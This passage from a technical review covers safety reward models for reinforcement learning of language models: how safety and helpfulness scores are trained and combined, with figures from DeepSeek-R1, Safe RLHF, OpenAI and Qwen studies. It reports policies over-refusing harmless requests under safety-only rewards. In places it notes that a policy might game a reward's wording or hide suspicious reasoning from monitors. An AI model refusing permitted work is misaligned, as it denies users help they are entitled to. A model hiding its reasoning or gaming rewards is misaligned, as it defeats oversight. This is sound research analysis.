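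GRPO loses part of this benefit because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. If three safe responses have logits of 4, 5 and 6, their probabilities of being safe are 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998, but their advantages are −1.36, 0.36 and 1.00. The update is as strong as if one of the responses had been dangerous, and it favours the response that the classifier rates most likely to be safe, which will often be a curt refusal.

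Some developers keep such small differences and others discard them. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a reward that keeps them by dividing a guard model's probability for the word "safe" by the sum of its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, give a reward of 0.75. In one experiment, the Qwen team instead gave a reward of 1 for a safe verdict and 0 for any other, including "controversial". Three safe responses then get the same reward and cause no update. For the same reason, the team removed prompts on which all eight sampled responses were safe or all eight were unsafe.

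Even a clean safety score does not measure helpfulness. When a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained on Qwen's 0-or-1 reward alone, its refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 95.2%. The section "Combining the two scores" covers remedies.

### DeepSeek-R1's safety model

DeepSeek used point-wise training for its safety reward model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the data consisted of 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, each labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under predefined guidelines. The training settings were the same as for the helpfulness model, with one pass through the data in batches of 256. That comes to about 414 updates if each prompt had one response.

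The published accounts disagree on how the safety reward model was trained. The main text describes a point-wise method, but the supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describes both reward models as trained on "ranked responses", which would mean pairwise training for safety as well. The main text is probably right about the safety model, because it gives the size of the dataset and the two labels and explicitly contrasts the point-wise method with the pairwise loss of the helpfulness model, whereas the supplement covers both models in a single sentence. The two descriptions could also be loosely compatible, since a safe response and an unsafe one to the same prompt form a ranking.

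*DeepSeek-R1* defines the safety reward as the reward model's output for a response but doesn't specify whether that output is the logit or the probability. The choice affects which responses gain most. With logits of 4, 5 and 6, using the logits would give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the middle response would gain nothing.

### Whether to score the reasoning

A reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before its final answer. DeepSeek's helpfulness model scored only the final answer, but its safety model scored the reasoning too, to catch harmful content anywhere in the generation. The Qwen team's guard model assessed the reasoning and the answer separately, and the reward was 1 only if both were safe. In the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, by contrast, Yuan and colleagues had both the safety and helpfulness reward models score only the final response.

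One reason to score the reasoning is that it can itself be harmful. A policy might write a complete script for deceiving someone's mother in its reasoning, then politely refuse in its response. Anyone who can see the reasoning then has the script, and the developer can't hide the reasoning of a model whose weights are public.

There are also reasons to hide the policy's reasoning from the safety model. A policy has to think about a harmful act to recognise it. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the question about igniting fireworks material, it identified the possible use in explosive devices in its reasoning and then worked out which details to withhold. A safety model that gave low scores to reasoning about explosives might discourage that analysis. DeepSeek's reason for hiding the reasoning from its helpfulness model applies here too. The policy might also learn to keep suspicious thoughts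 out of its written reasoning while still acting on them, which would make the reasoning less useful to people who monitor it.

Reasoning is also hard to classify, because it is long and informal and often includes ideas that the model goes on to reject. The Qwen team labelled a test set of reasoning and responses by hand. Seven earlier guard models had F1 scores between 59.3 and 81.1 on this set, and Qwen's best guard model scored 84.0. A reward based on such classifications will sometimes penalise harmless reasoning.

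No experiment in these papers trains the same policy both ways, so the choice rests on these arguments. They favour DeepSeek's approach when users can read the reasoning, and OpenAI's when the developer can withhold the reasoning from users and wants it to stay informative.

### Adding a zero point to rankings

Before DeepSeek-R1, developers often collected safety rankings, which don't establish what score separates safe responses from unsafe ones, and then looked for a way to recover that threshold. For Llama 2, Meta collected ranked pairs and also recorded which responses were safe. Both responses were safe or both were unsafe in 82% of the pairs, so the rankings of those pairs gave no information about the threshold. Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

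Meta then added a term to the pairwise loss that used safety labels to train the model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. Ranking accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe responses that the model caught at a fixed threshold of 0.5 rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues built the zero point into the model from the start. Their safety model, which they call a cost model, gives higher scores to more harmful responses, and zero marks the boundary. Let $y_1$ be the more harmful response of a pair and $y_2$ the less harmful one, and let $s$ be +1 for a response that raters marked unsafe and −1 for one they marked safe. The loss for the pair is

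$$L = -\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1\,C(x,y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2\,C(x,y_2)\big)$$

The first term is the standard pairwise loss. The other two are point-wise losses, which push the cost of an unsafe response above zero and the cost of a safe response below zero. Dai and colleagues interpret them as comparisons with an imaginary response that lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. An unsafe response is more harmful than the imaginary one and a safe response is less harmful, so the whole loss still follows the Bradley–Terry model.

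Suppose both responses in a pair are unsafe and have costs of 1.5 and 0.5. The ranking term is 0.31 and the other two terms are 0.20 and 0.47, for a total of 0.99. If the costs were −0.5 and −1.5, the ranking term would still be 0.31, but the total would be 2.99, because the model would be classifying two unsafe responses as safe.

In the first round of training, the cost model correctly ranked 74.5% of test pairs and classified 95.6% of responses. In the second round, the researchers began adding prompts from their own attacks on the policy, and classification accuracy fell to 84.5%, probably in part because these prompts were harder.

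When Dai and colleagues instead used the logit of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, the policy's harmlessness improved much less. This is evidence against purely point-wise designs such as DeepSeek's, though it comes from one 7-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4 as the judge. A classifier gets the same label for mild and severe violations, so it isn't trained to score severe ones worse, as a model trained on rankings is. Graded labels can also teach a model this order. Yuan and colleagues' safety score runs from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for minor or borderline violations, and they multiply it by a helpfulness score to get the reward.

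### Building the score from small judgments

OpenAI had earlier tried to avoid training a safety model on labelled responses at all. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started from two documents. A content policy sorted requests into categories, and a behaviour policy assigned each category an ideal kind of response: comply, refuse briefly, or decline with sympathy, as when someone asks about methods of self-harm. They then broke these documents into statements that are true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". Despite the method's name, its score is not a rule-based reward in the sense of a fixed check, because a language model judges each statement. Its probability of answering "yes" becomes a feature $\phi_i$, and the total reward is

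$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons.

To set the weights $w_i$, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four responses to each prompt, including an ideal one and some with deliberate faults. For each pair of responses, the fitting procedure penalises the weights unless the better one scores at least 1 point higher. The following invented example, about the man and his mother's savings, assumes the judge is certain of every answer.

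| Response | Helpfulness score | Refuses (+3) | Judgmental (−2) | Complies (−4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal | −1.0 | yes | no | no | 2.0 |
| Refusal that scolds him | −0.5 | yes | yes | no | 0.5 |
| Advice on persuading her | 3.0 | no | no | yes | −1.0 |

The helpfulness score alone would rank the harmful advice first. With these weights the order is right and each gap is 1.5, so there is no penalty. Fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 features for each kind of response. The researchers refined the judge's instructions using just 518 responses labelled by people. But the judge has to be a capable model. The largest model judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest 43.8%.

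For comparison, Mu and colleagues had experienced annotators rate responses to the same safety prompts, and trained an ordinary reward model on those ratings together with the helpfulness data. The first policy trained against it refused every safe request in the test set. The annotators' instructions hadn't said how often safe requests should be paired with a refusal as a bad example, and only a third were. Across the safety data, refusals appeared as good responses three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. Safety examples made up only 1% of the reward model's data, yet this imbalance was enough to make refusals score almost as well as helpful answers. The researchers added refusals as bad examples and trained again. The table shows how researchers on the team judged the final policies without knowing which model had written each response.

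| Source of the safety reward | Responses without disallowed content (%) | Safe requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6 | 98.1 |
| Human ratings, corrected | 100.0 | 84.7 |
| Yes-or-no judgments | 97.3 | 97.0 |

The policy trained on human ratings was safer, although the one trained on yes-or-no judgments had the better balance. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, Meta's Llama Guard 2 flagged unsafe content in 1.2% of responses from the policy trained on human ratings, compared with 4.8% from the other. A developer mainly worried about a rare catastrophic answer might reasonably choose the policy trained on human ratings.

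Mistakes are also easier to correct, regardless of this trade-off. In one experiment, annotators judging responses to self-harm requests favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to people elsewhere. Removing that preference from a trained reward model means collecting or relabelling data, whereas Mu and colleagues could rewrite one statement.

The rubrics described earlier still score separate criteria, but OpenAI's view of the ideal response changed. In 2024, OpenAI considered a short apology and a refusal the best answer to a request for criminal advice. By 2025, Yuan and colleagues were training models to give whatever general information the policy allows, or to refuse with a reason and an alternative.

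### Taking the guidelines as input

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* presents an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that takes a safety policy as input along with the conversation, so it needs no retraining when the policy changes. The reward is high if the model assigns more probability to "safe" than to "unsafe". The researchers, from Johns Hopkins University and Meta, had to prevent the model from ignoring the policy and relying on what it had already learned about safety.

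The researchers used invented policies for real conversations. For each conversation, a language model proposed one new rule that the response would break and another that it would not. Adding the first rule to the policy makes a previously safe response unsafe, so the correct label is known without human annotation. The researchers also deleted rules at random, which can make an unsafe response safe.

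A second kind of synthetic data trains the reward model to account for severity. A language model listed types of violation within a category, ordered them from worst to mildest, and wrote guidelines that banned more or fewer of them. The reward model then learned to score the same response as safer under the lenient guideline than under the strict one. Because the language model might not write the guidelines as requested, the researchers tested every pair of guidelines. They kept a pair only if they could be 95% confident that the strict guideline catches more than 95% of what the lenient one catches. Passing this test takes at least 59 conversations, even if the strict guideline catches every one. Two of the researchers inspected 100 of the remaining pairs and found that 85% had the intended order.

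The training loss combines classification and ranking, like Dai and colleagues' loss, but the ranking part compares one response under two policies instead of two responses under one policy. The table gives F1 scores. The first two tests use policies that were not in the model's training data.

| Test | Configurable model | Same Llama model, untrained for this | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSApien (unusual policies) | 94.6 | 81.4 | 84.0 |
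| DynaBench (long custom policies) | 75.8 | 73.4 | 13.1 |
| BeaverTails (standard harms) | 91.1 | 76.2 | 83.9 |
| WildGuardMix (standard harms) | 95.3 | 91.2 | 95.0 |

Llama Guard 3, trained on a fixed list of harms, almost fails on DynaBench. The gain over the ordinary Llama model is large on CoSApien, which has only 200 prompts, and small on DynaBench. Removing the invented rules lowers the CoSApien score to 81.5, so most of the flexibility comes from those rules.

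Further tests show how closely the model follows the policy. Of the responses that broke exactly one rule, it labeled 84.3% "unsafe". When the researchers deleted that rule, the model still labeled about 72% unsafe. The figure fell to about 14% only when they replaced the rule with explicit permission. The model evidently applies a general standard of what is unsafe even without a specific rule, so a developer who wants to allow something has to say so in the policy. If a policy both banned and allowed the same content, the outcome depended on the subject. The model still flagged 83% of responses about financial crime but only 9% of those about privacy.

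The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy separately for each of five organisations' guidelines, such as those of a game developer and a publisher of children's books. For the reward, they multiplied the model's score by a helpfulness score. The results are averages over the five organisations for their online reinforcement learning method.

| Safety reward from | Safety (0 to 1) | Helpfulness | Combined score |
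|---|---|---|---|
| Configurable model | 0.81 | 4.80 | 3.87 |
| Untrained Llama model | 0.90 | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.73 | 4.44 | 3.25 |

The configurable model beat Llama Guard 3 on both helpfulness and safety, although the paper gives identical figures for Llama Guard 3 under two of the policies, which may be a copying error. It scored higher than the untrained Llama model on helpfulness but lower on safety, so its overall lead depends on how the combined score weighs the two. The researchers did not study whether a language model trained with its rewards would learn to follow the wording of a guideline while defeating its purpose. A reward model that closely follows a guideline's wording could be especially vulnerable to this.

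If a language model can follow a written policy when given one, a developer may not need a safety reward model. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, is given the policy and the request, while the other, the student, gets only the request. The student writes a response, and training moves its probability for each token toward the teacher's, until it behaves as though it had been given the policy. The training prompts are those on which the two copies behave most differently. This method needs no labels or scores, but the student can learn to apply the policy only about as well as the teacher does.

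## Combining the two scores

A developer who has a helpfulness score and a safety score for each response needs a rule for combining them into one reward, because the optimiser works with a single number. The five rules in common use mostly agree when the most helpful response is also safe, but they differ on dual-use requests, which could serve a harmless or harmful purpose.

Either the man with the confused mother or his worried brother might ask the earlier question of how swindlers win an old person's trust. The policy writes four responses, and the two reward models score each one from 0 to 1. The scores here are invented.

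| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Full script, with what to tell her on each visit | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Overview of common tricks and their warning signs | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Refusal with alternatives, such as ways to protect a relative | 0.5 | 1.0 |

OpenAI's 2025 policy, which allows broad overviews of criminal tactics but not actionable instructions, would favour the overview.

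### A weighted sum

Write $h$ for the helpfulness score and $s$ for the safety score. The simplest rule adds them, with a weight $w$ on safety:

$$R = h + w\,s$$

With a weight of 1, the script scores 1.05, the bare refusal 1.10, the overview 1.60 and the refusal with alternatives 1.50. The overview scores highest at any weight between about 0.31 and 2. The script scores highest at lower weights, and the refusal with alternatives at higher ones. The bare refusal never scores highest, because the refusal with alternatives is just as safe and more helpful.

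With a sum, enough helpfulness can make up for harm. If the policy had written only the script and a curt refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.04, the script would score 1.05 and the refusal 1.04, so training would make the script more likely. A higher weight on safety prevents this, but the same weight applies to every prompt, so it also favours refusals where a careful answer would have been better. Mu and colleagues' method and the Meta system that Han and colleagues describe both use a sum.

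GRPO's normalisation can also hide how much better one response is than another. Suppose each score can only be 0 or 1, and the policy writes two responses, one of which fails on both scores. If the other passes on one score, the sums are 0 and 1, and if it passes on both, they are 0 and 2. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages in either case, although passing on both is clearly better. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) normalises each score within the group before adding the results. This worked better than normalising the sum on tool use, mathematics and coding. In one mathematics experiment, it raised accuracy on AIME by up to 6.3% and kept more responses within the length limit.

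None of those tasks involved safety, where separate normalisation has a drawback. It divides each score by its own spread, so the effective weight on safety changes from group to group. In the swindler example, the safety scores vary more than the helpfulness scores, which lowers the effective weight from 1 to 0.82 and ranks the bare refusal below the script. In a group of entirely safe responses, with safety scores between 0.98 and 1.00, the method would magnify those differences until they counted as much as helpfulness.

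Liu, Dong and colleagues also found that weights do not reliably set priorities between rewards. When one reward is much easier to earn than another, training often maximises the easier one regardless of the weights. A policy can earn a safety reward very easily by refusing requests.

Correlation between the scores also distorts their weights. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards strengthen each other's influence on the sum. Helpfulness and safety tend to conflict on risky prompts, so they should weaken each other's influence. Their correlation in the example is −0.77. If both scores have a standard deviation and a weight of 1, each score's covariance with the sum is 0.23, compared with 1 if the scores were uncorrelated.

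### Routing by prompt

A developer can avoid choosing a weight by using only one score for each prompt:

$$R = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the prompt belongs to the safety dataset} \\ h & \text{if it belongs to the helpfulness dataset} \end{cases}$$

*DeepSeek-R1* uses this rule for general prompts, with small additions for format and language. The two scores don't have to be on the same scale.

The question about swindlers has to go into one dataset or the other, though. In the helpfulness dataset, the script scores highest, at 0.95. In the safety dataset, the two refusals tie at 1.0, ahead of the overview at 0.9, which leads to over-refusal. A safety score doesn't distinguish a refusal that offers alternatives from one that offers nothing, and a bare refusal is easier to learn because the same sentence works for every prompt.

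DeepSeek's policy also trained on helpfulness prompts, where refusals presumably scored badly, so refusing everything would not have scored well overall. The risk of needless refusals is greatest for harmless requests that resemble the safety prompts, such as the worried brother's question, which may look just like the swindler's.

A safety-only reward, without helpfulness prompts to counteract it, can train a policy to refuse almost everything. In the Qwen experiment, the refusal rate rose above 95%. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) also tested training on a guard model's feedback alone. The smallest model drifted into refusing nearly everything, but the larger ones became more helpful on harmless prompts.

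*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses routing with a precaution against over-refusal. The score comes from OpenAI's moderation service for harmful prompts, and from a general reward model for harmless and ambiguous ones. This gave a better trade-off between safety and refusals than using the general reward model for every prompt. But ambiguous prompts, which could lead to harmful answers, get no dedicated safety score. If the general reward model scored the swindler's script as our helpfulness model does, training would favour the script.

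### A threshold switch

For Llama 2, Meta combined routing with a check on each response:

$$R = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } s < 0.15 \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If nobody has tagged the question about swindlers, the script's safety score of 0.1 is low enough to replace its helpfulness score as the reward. The other responses are rewarded with their helpfulness scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.5, so the overview gets the highest reward. The bare refusal ties with the script because the rule treats helpfulness and safety scores as if they were on the same scale. If the question has been tagged, every response is rewarded with its safety score, and the refusals tie for first place, as they do under routing.

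Meta chose the threshold of 0.15 by testing it on labelled responses. Its precision was 0.89 (89% of the responses below it were unsafe) and its recall was 0.55 (55% of the unsafe responses fell below it). For every 1,000 unsafe responses, the threshold therefore flags 550 and misses 450. It also flags about 68 safe responses, since the total flagged is 618 (550 divided by 0.89).

A higher threshold would catch more unsafe responses, but also more safe ones. Each false alarm replaces a good answer's helpfulness score with a very low safety score, which teaches the policy to avoid that answer. Missed unsafe responses matter mainly on untagged prompts, because on tagged prompts the safety score is the reward anyway, so the rule depends heavily on how the prompts are tagged.

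The switch also makes the reward jump. If small changes to the script raised its safety score from 0.14 to 0.16, its reward would rise from 0.14 to 0.95. Training therefore strongly rewards such changes, but doesn't reward making the response any safer after that.

The Qwen team used a stricter switch to prevent the over-refusal described above. It capped the reward at −10 for an unsafe response and at −5 for a refusal, and gave every other response its ordinary helpfulness score. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives these results for the model answering without written reasoning, in per cent:

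| Reward | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refusals | Wins on Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Safety only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| Safety, refusals and helpfulness | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated refusals and slightly improved the model's general answers. The measured loss in safety, compared with the safety-only reward, depends on the judge. It was almost zero under WildGuard, a separate guard model, but the larger Qwen model rated 13.5% of the responses unsafe.

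Capping the reward for every refusal also discourages justified ones. If someone asks how to forge his mother's signature, the best response is to decline and explain the legal route. If the classifier counts that as a refusal, the response gets at most −5, the same cap as a bare "no". The policy gets a higher reward for a harmless response that the classifier doesn't count as a refusal, even if it is evasive.

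### Measuring over-refusal

The Qwen team's test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, but the report doesn't specify whether its refusal rates cover both, which makes them hard to interpret. The safety-only policy had a refusal rate of 96.6%. That would be defensible if it covered only the harmful prompts. If it covers all 2,210, the policy must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones.

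Meta tested Llama 2 models for false refusals on ordinary requests and on 210 borderline prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. One such prompt asked for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Meta kept the helpfulness training data at about 900,000 examples and increased the safety data in steps from zero to about 100,000 examples. The average helpfulness score stayed constant, but false refusals became more common on both sets of prompts. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests but a much higher percentage of borderline prompts. Neither an average helpfulness score nor a test on ordinary requests alone would therefore reveal most of the problem.

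Refusals are also hard to identify accurately. On one test set, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard model found 98.4% of the refusals, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was not a refusal. When the same classifier supplies part of the reward, as it did in the Qwen experiment, such errors penalise useful answers for sounding cautious.

### A constraint with a multiplier

Instead of choosing a weight, a developer can set a limit on harm and let training find the weight that meets it. Dai and colleagues introduced this approach for language models with Safe RLHF in 2023. Their cost model gives unsafe responses a positive cost $c$ and safe ones a negative cost, and the policy should solve

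$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[h] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le 0$$

The standard way to solve such a problem, the Lagrangian method, moves the constraint into the reward:

$$R = h - \lambda\,c$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty for harm. Training alternates between improving the policy with $\lambda$ fixed and adjusting $\lambda$. The multiplier rises when the average cost is above zero and falls when the average cost is below zero, but $\lambda$ itself never becomes negative.

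In the swindler example, let the cost be 0.5 minus the safety score. The script then has a cost of 0.4, the overview −0.4 and each refusal −0.5. The reward becomes $h + \lambda s - 0.5\lambda$. The last term is the same for every response, so the ranking is the same as under a weighted sum with $\lambda$ as the weight on safety. The script ranks highest when $\lambda$ is below about 0.31, the overview when it is between 0.31 and 2, and the refusal with alternatives when it is above 2.

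Suppose training starts with $\lambda$ at zero. The script has the higher combined score, so the policy shifts toward it, the average cost becomes positive, and $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 0.31, the overview scores higher, the policy shifts toward it, the average cost turns negative, and $\lambda$ falls again. If this were the only prompt and there were no KL penalty, the best policy within the limit would give the script half the time and the overview the other half. Its average helpfulness would be 0.825, compared with 0.7 for always giving the overview. Its average cost would be exactly zero, so it would satisfy the constraint while giving half of users instructions for fraud.

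Dai and colleagues add a safety margin $d$ to the average cost before comparing it with zero. In this example, a margin of 0.2 would cut the script's share to a quarter, and a margin of 0.4 would eliminate it. They first wrote the constraint to require every response to every prompt to be safe, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they constrained the average cost instead.

### What Safe RLHF achieved

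Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, and ran three rounds of collecting comparisons, fitting the helpfulness and safety models, and training the policy. On their test prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The final model also scored 364 Elo points higher than the original on helpfulness and 238 points higher on harmlessness in human comparisons, which correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80%.

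These gains came from the whole procedure, including new prompts from attacks on the model, so they don't isolate the effect of the constraint. To test the constraint separately, Dai and colleagues trained policies with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or safety but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still preferred the policy trained with the adjustable multiplier.

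With a fixed multiplier, the constrained reward is a weighted sum, so the advantage must come from changing the weight during training or from finding a better weight than the seven tested. Either would be useful in practice, but the comparison involved only one small model from 2023.

Alternating updates to the policy and the multiplier can also make both oscillate, as in the example. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes an update rule and proves that, under its assumptions, the latest policy itself converges.

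### When a safe average hides unsafe responses

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) named the main weakness of Safe RLHF "safety compensation", in which an extremely cautious answer to one user makes up for a harmful answer to another. If the cost model gives −10 to the response to one prompt and 5 to the response to another, the average of −2.5 satisfies the constraint, but the second response is still unsafe.

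Their remedy is to count only costs above zero:

$$R = h - \lambda \max(c, 0)$$

A very safe response then can't offset an unsafe one. In the swindler example, the script's reward is $0.95 - 0.4\lambda$ and the other three responses keep their helpfulness scores. The overview has the highest reward once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.625, and raising $\lambda$ further never makes a refusal score higher than the overview. The method also removes a source of over-refusal, because a response gains nothing by being safer than the boundary requires. Since costs are never negative, their average can't offset earlier violations, so the multiplier can only rise, up to a cap.

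Peng and colleagues compared their method with Safe RLHF on two starting models. A lower average cost means safer responses.

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe according to cost model (%) | Safe according to GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0 | 23.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6 | 51.2 |
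| Alpaca-7B | Rectified | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | – | 7.51 | 41.6 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Rectified | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5 | 68.6 |

In the Llama policy trained with Safe RLHF, very safe responses clearly compensate for unsafe ones in the average. Its average cost is −6.92, far below the limit of zero, yet 23% of its responses are unsafe. The Llama comparison is fairer than the Alpaca one because Peng and colleagues trained both Llama policies themselves, whereas for Alpaca they used the Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released. The cost model may underestimate the share of unsafe responses for both methods, since it also supplied the training signal. GPT-4 classified many more responses as unsafe, but the ranking of the methods was the same.

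An average has another weakness, which is that developers can only estimate it from a sample of prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set some prompts aside before training. They train the policy under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, then compute an upper bound on its average cost from the held-out prompts:

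$$U = \bar{c} + t\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average cost on $m$ held-out prompts, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the costs, and $t$ depends on the confidence required (about 1.28 for 90% with a large sample). If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model. Suppose the average cost is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 4. With 4,000 held-out prompts, the bound is −0.02 and the policy passes. With 1,000, the bound is 0.06 and it fails, because the sample is too small to rule out an average above zero.

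The researchers allowed a failure rate of 10% and saw no failures in 30 trials with a small model. If the true rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would happen only about 4% of the time. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 rated the new policy's response more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It rated the new policy's response less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29.

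The guarantee covers only the average cost, so safety compensation can still occur. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test and that the cost model's scores are correct. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues fitted their cost model to comparisons alone, without the safe-or-unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues had used to set the zero point. A cost below zero therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a response is safe, even with a high-confidence bound on the average.

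*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. The method sorts the costs of the new policy's responses from lowest to highest, does the same for a reference policy, and compares the two lists rank by rank. Ideally, the new policy should be at least as safe at every rank, including the worst responses. A developer can give the highest costs more weight, for example in a medical application. The resulting policies were about as helpful as Safe RLHF's and more harmless, including on a separate set of harmful requests.

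The actual constraint is looser than that ideal. It adds up the gaps at the ranks where the new policy is safer and requires a minimum total, but ignores the ranks where the new policy is worse. If the reference policy's costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the new policy's are −9, 2, 3 and 6, the total improvement is large even though the worst response is more harmful. Giving more weight to the highest costs makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

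All these methods fix the trade-off during training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward and cost while the model generates a response. A developer could then adjust the balance without retraining the model.

### A product

OpenAI multiplies the two scores in its safe-completion training, which it used for GPT-5:

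$$R = h \cdot s$$

In the swindler example, the script gets 0.095, the bare refusal 0.1, the overview 0.63 and the refusal with alternatives 0.5. A response must be both helpful and safe to score well, so the overview scores highest without a weight, a tag or a threshold. If a response has a safety score of zero, being more helpful doesn't raise its combined score.

OpenAI's definition of helpfulness matters as much as the multiplication. In the method Yuan and colleagues describe, a response can score well by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's wider interests, for instance with a well-explained refusal and a useful alternative. If helpfulness meant only doing what was asked, that refusal might score 0.1, and the policy would have little reason to offer more than a bare refusal when a request has no safe answer.

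The product's weakness is that it hardly distinguishes a useless response from a dangerous one at the bottom of the scale. The script scores only 0.005 below the bare refusal. If the safety model had given the script 0.11 instead of 0.10, the script would have scored 0.1045, more than the refusal. A group containing only those two responses would then teach the policy to write the script, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would make that update as strong as any other. A developer who considers a dangerous answer far worse than an unhelpful one can't express this with a plain product, because neither answer can get a reward below zero.

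Multiplication also requires scores with a meaningful zero. Adding 2 to every helpfulness score would not change the ranking under a weighted sum, but under a product the refusal with alternatives would score 2.5 and beat the overview at 2.43. Pairwise training leaves such constants undetermined, so a developer can't simply multiply the output of an ordinary helpfulness reward model by a safety score. If the helpfulness score were negative, a lower safety score would raise the reward.

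### The safe-completion experiments

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had the same architecture, pre-training and amount of safety training, but one learned to comply or refuse while the other learned safe completions. The second pair was OpenAI's o3, trained with refusals, and GPT-5 Thinking, trained with safe completions. These two also differ in general ability, so their results are weaker evidence about the training method.

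The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. About two-thirds of the prompts concerned illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model labelled each response safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 (a bare refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 4 (a full answer). It also classified the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious.

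In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones, except for a small decline on malicious requests for illicit help. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and it was more helpful on all three kinds.

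The large gain on malicious prompts partly reflects the rating scale, which gives a bare refusal 1, safety advice 2, and useful alternatives 3. Yuan and colleagues trained one model to add advice and alternatives and the other to leave them out, so successful training should produce a gain of about a point, whether or not users with bad intentions benefit from the advice.

The unsafe responses also became less severe. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the controlled pair, both models scored the same on safety on these prompts, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

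People reached similar conclusions. Three to five reviewers compared the responses to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Model | Responses rated safe | Rated more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

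Ties account for the rest of the helpfulness comparisons. Reviewers also gave the controlled model trained with safe completions the lowest safety rating a third less often than its counterpart, and gave GPT-5 that rating half as often as o3.

The experiments support safe-completion training as a whole more than they support multiplying the scores. The controlled models also differed in their supervised examples, which taught one of them to choose between a full answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives. Yuan and colleagues did not train a model that used the same examples and the same two reward models but combined the scores in a weighted sum. In the swindler example, a sum with any weight between 0.31 and 2 would have favored the same response as multiplication.

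## Testing a reward model before training on it

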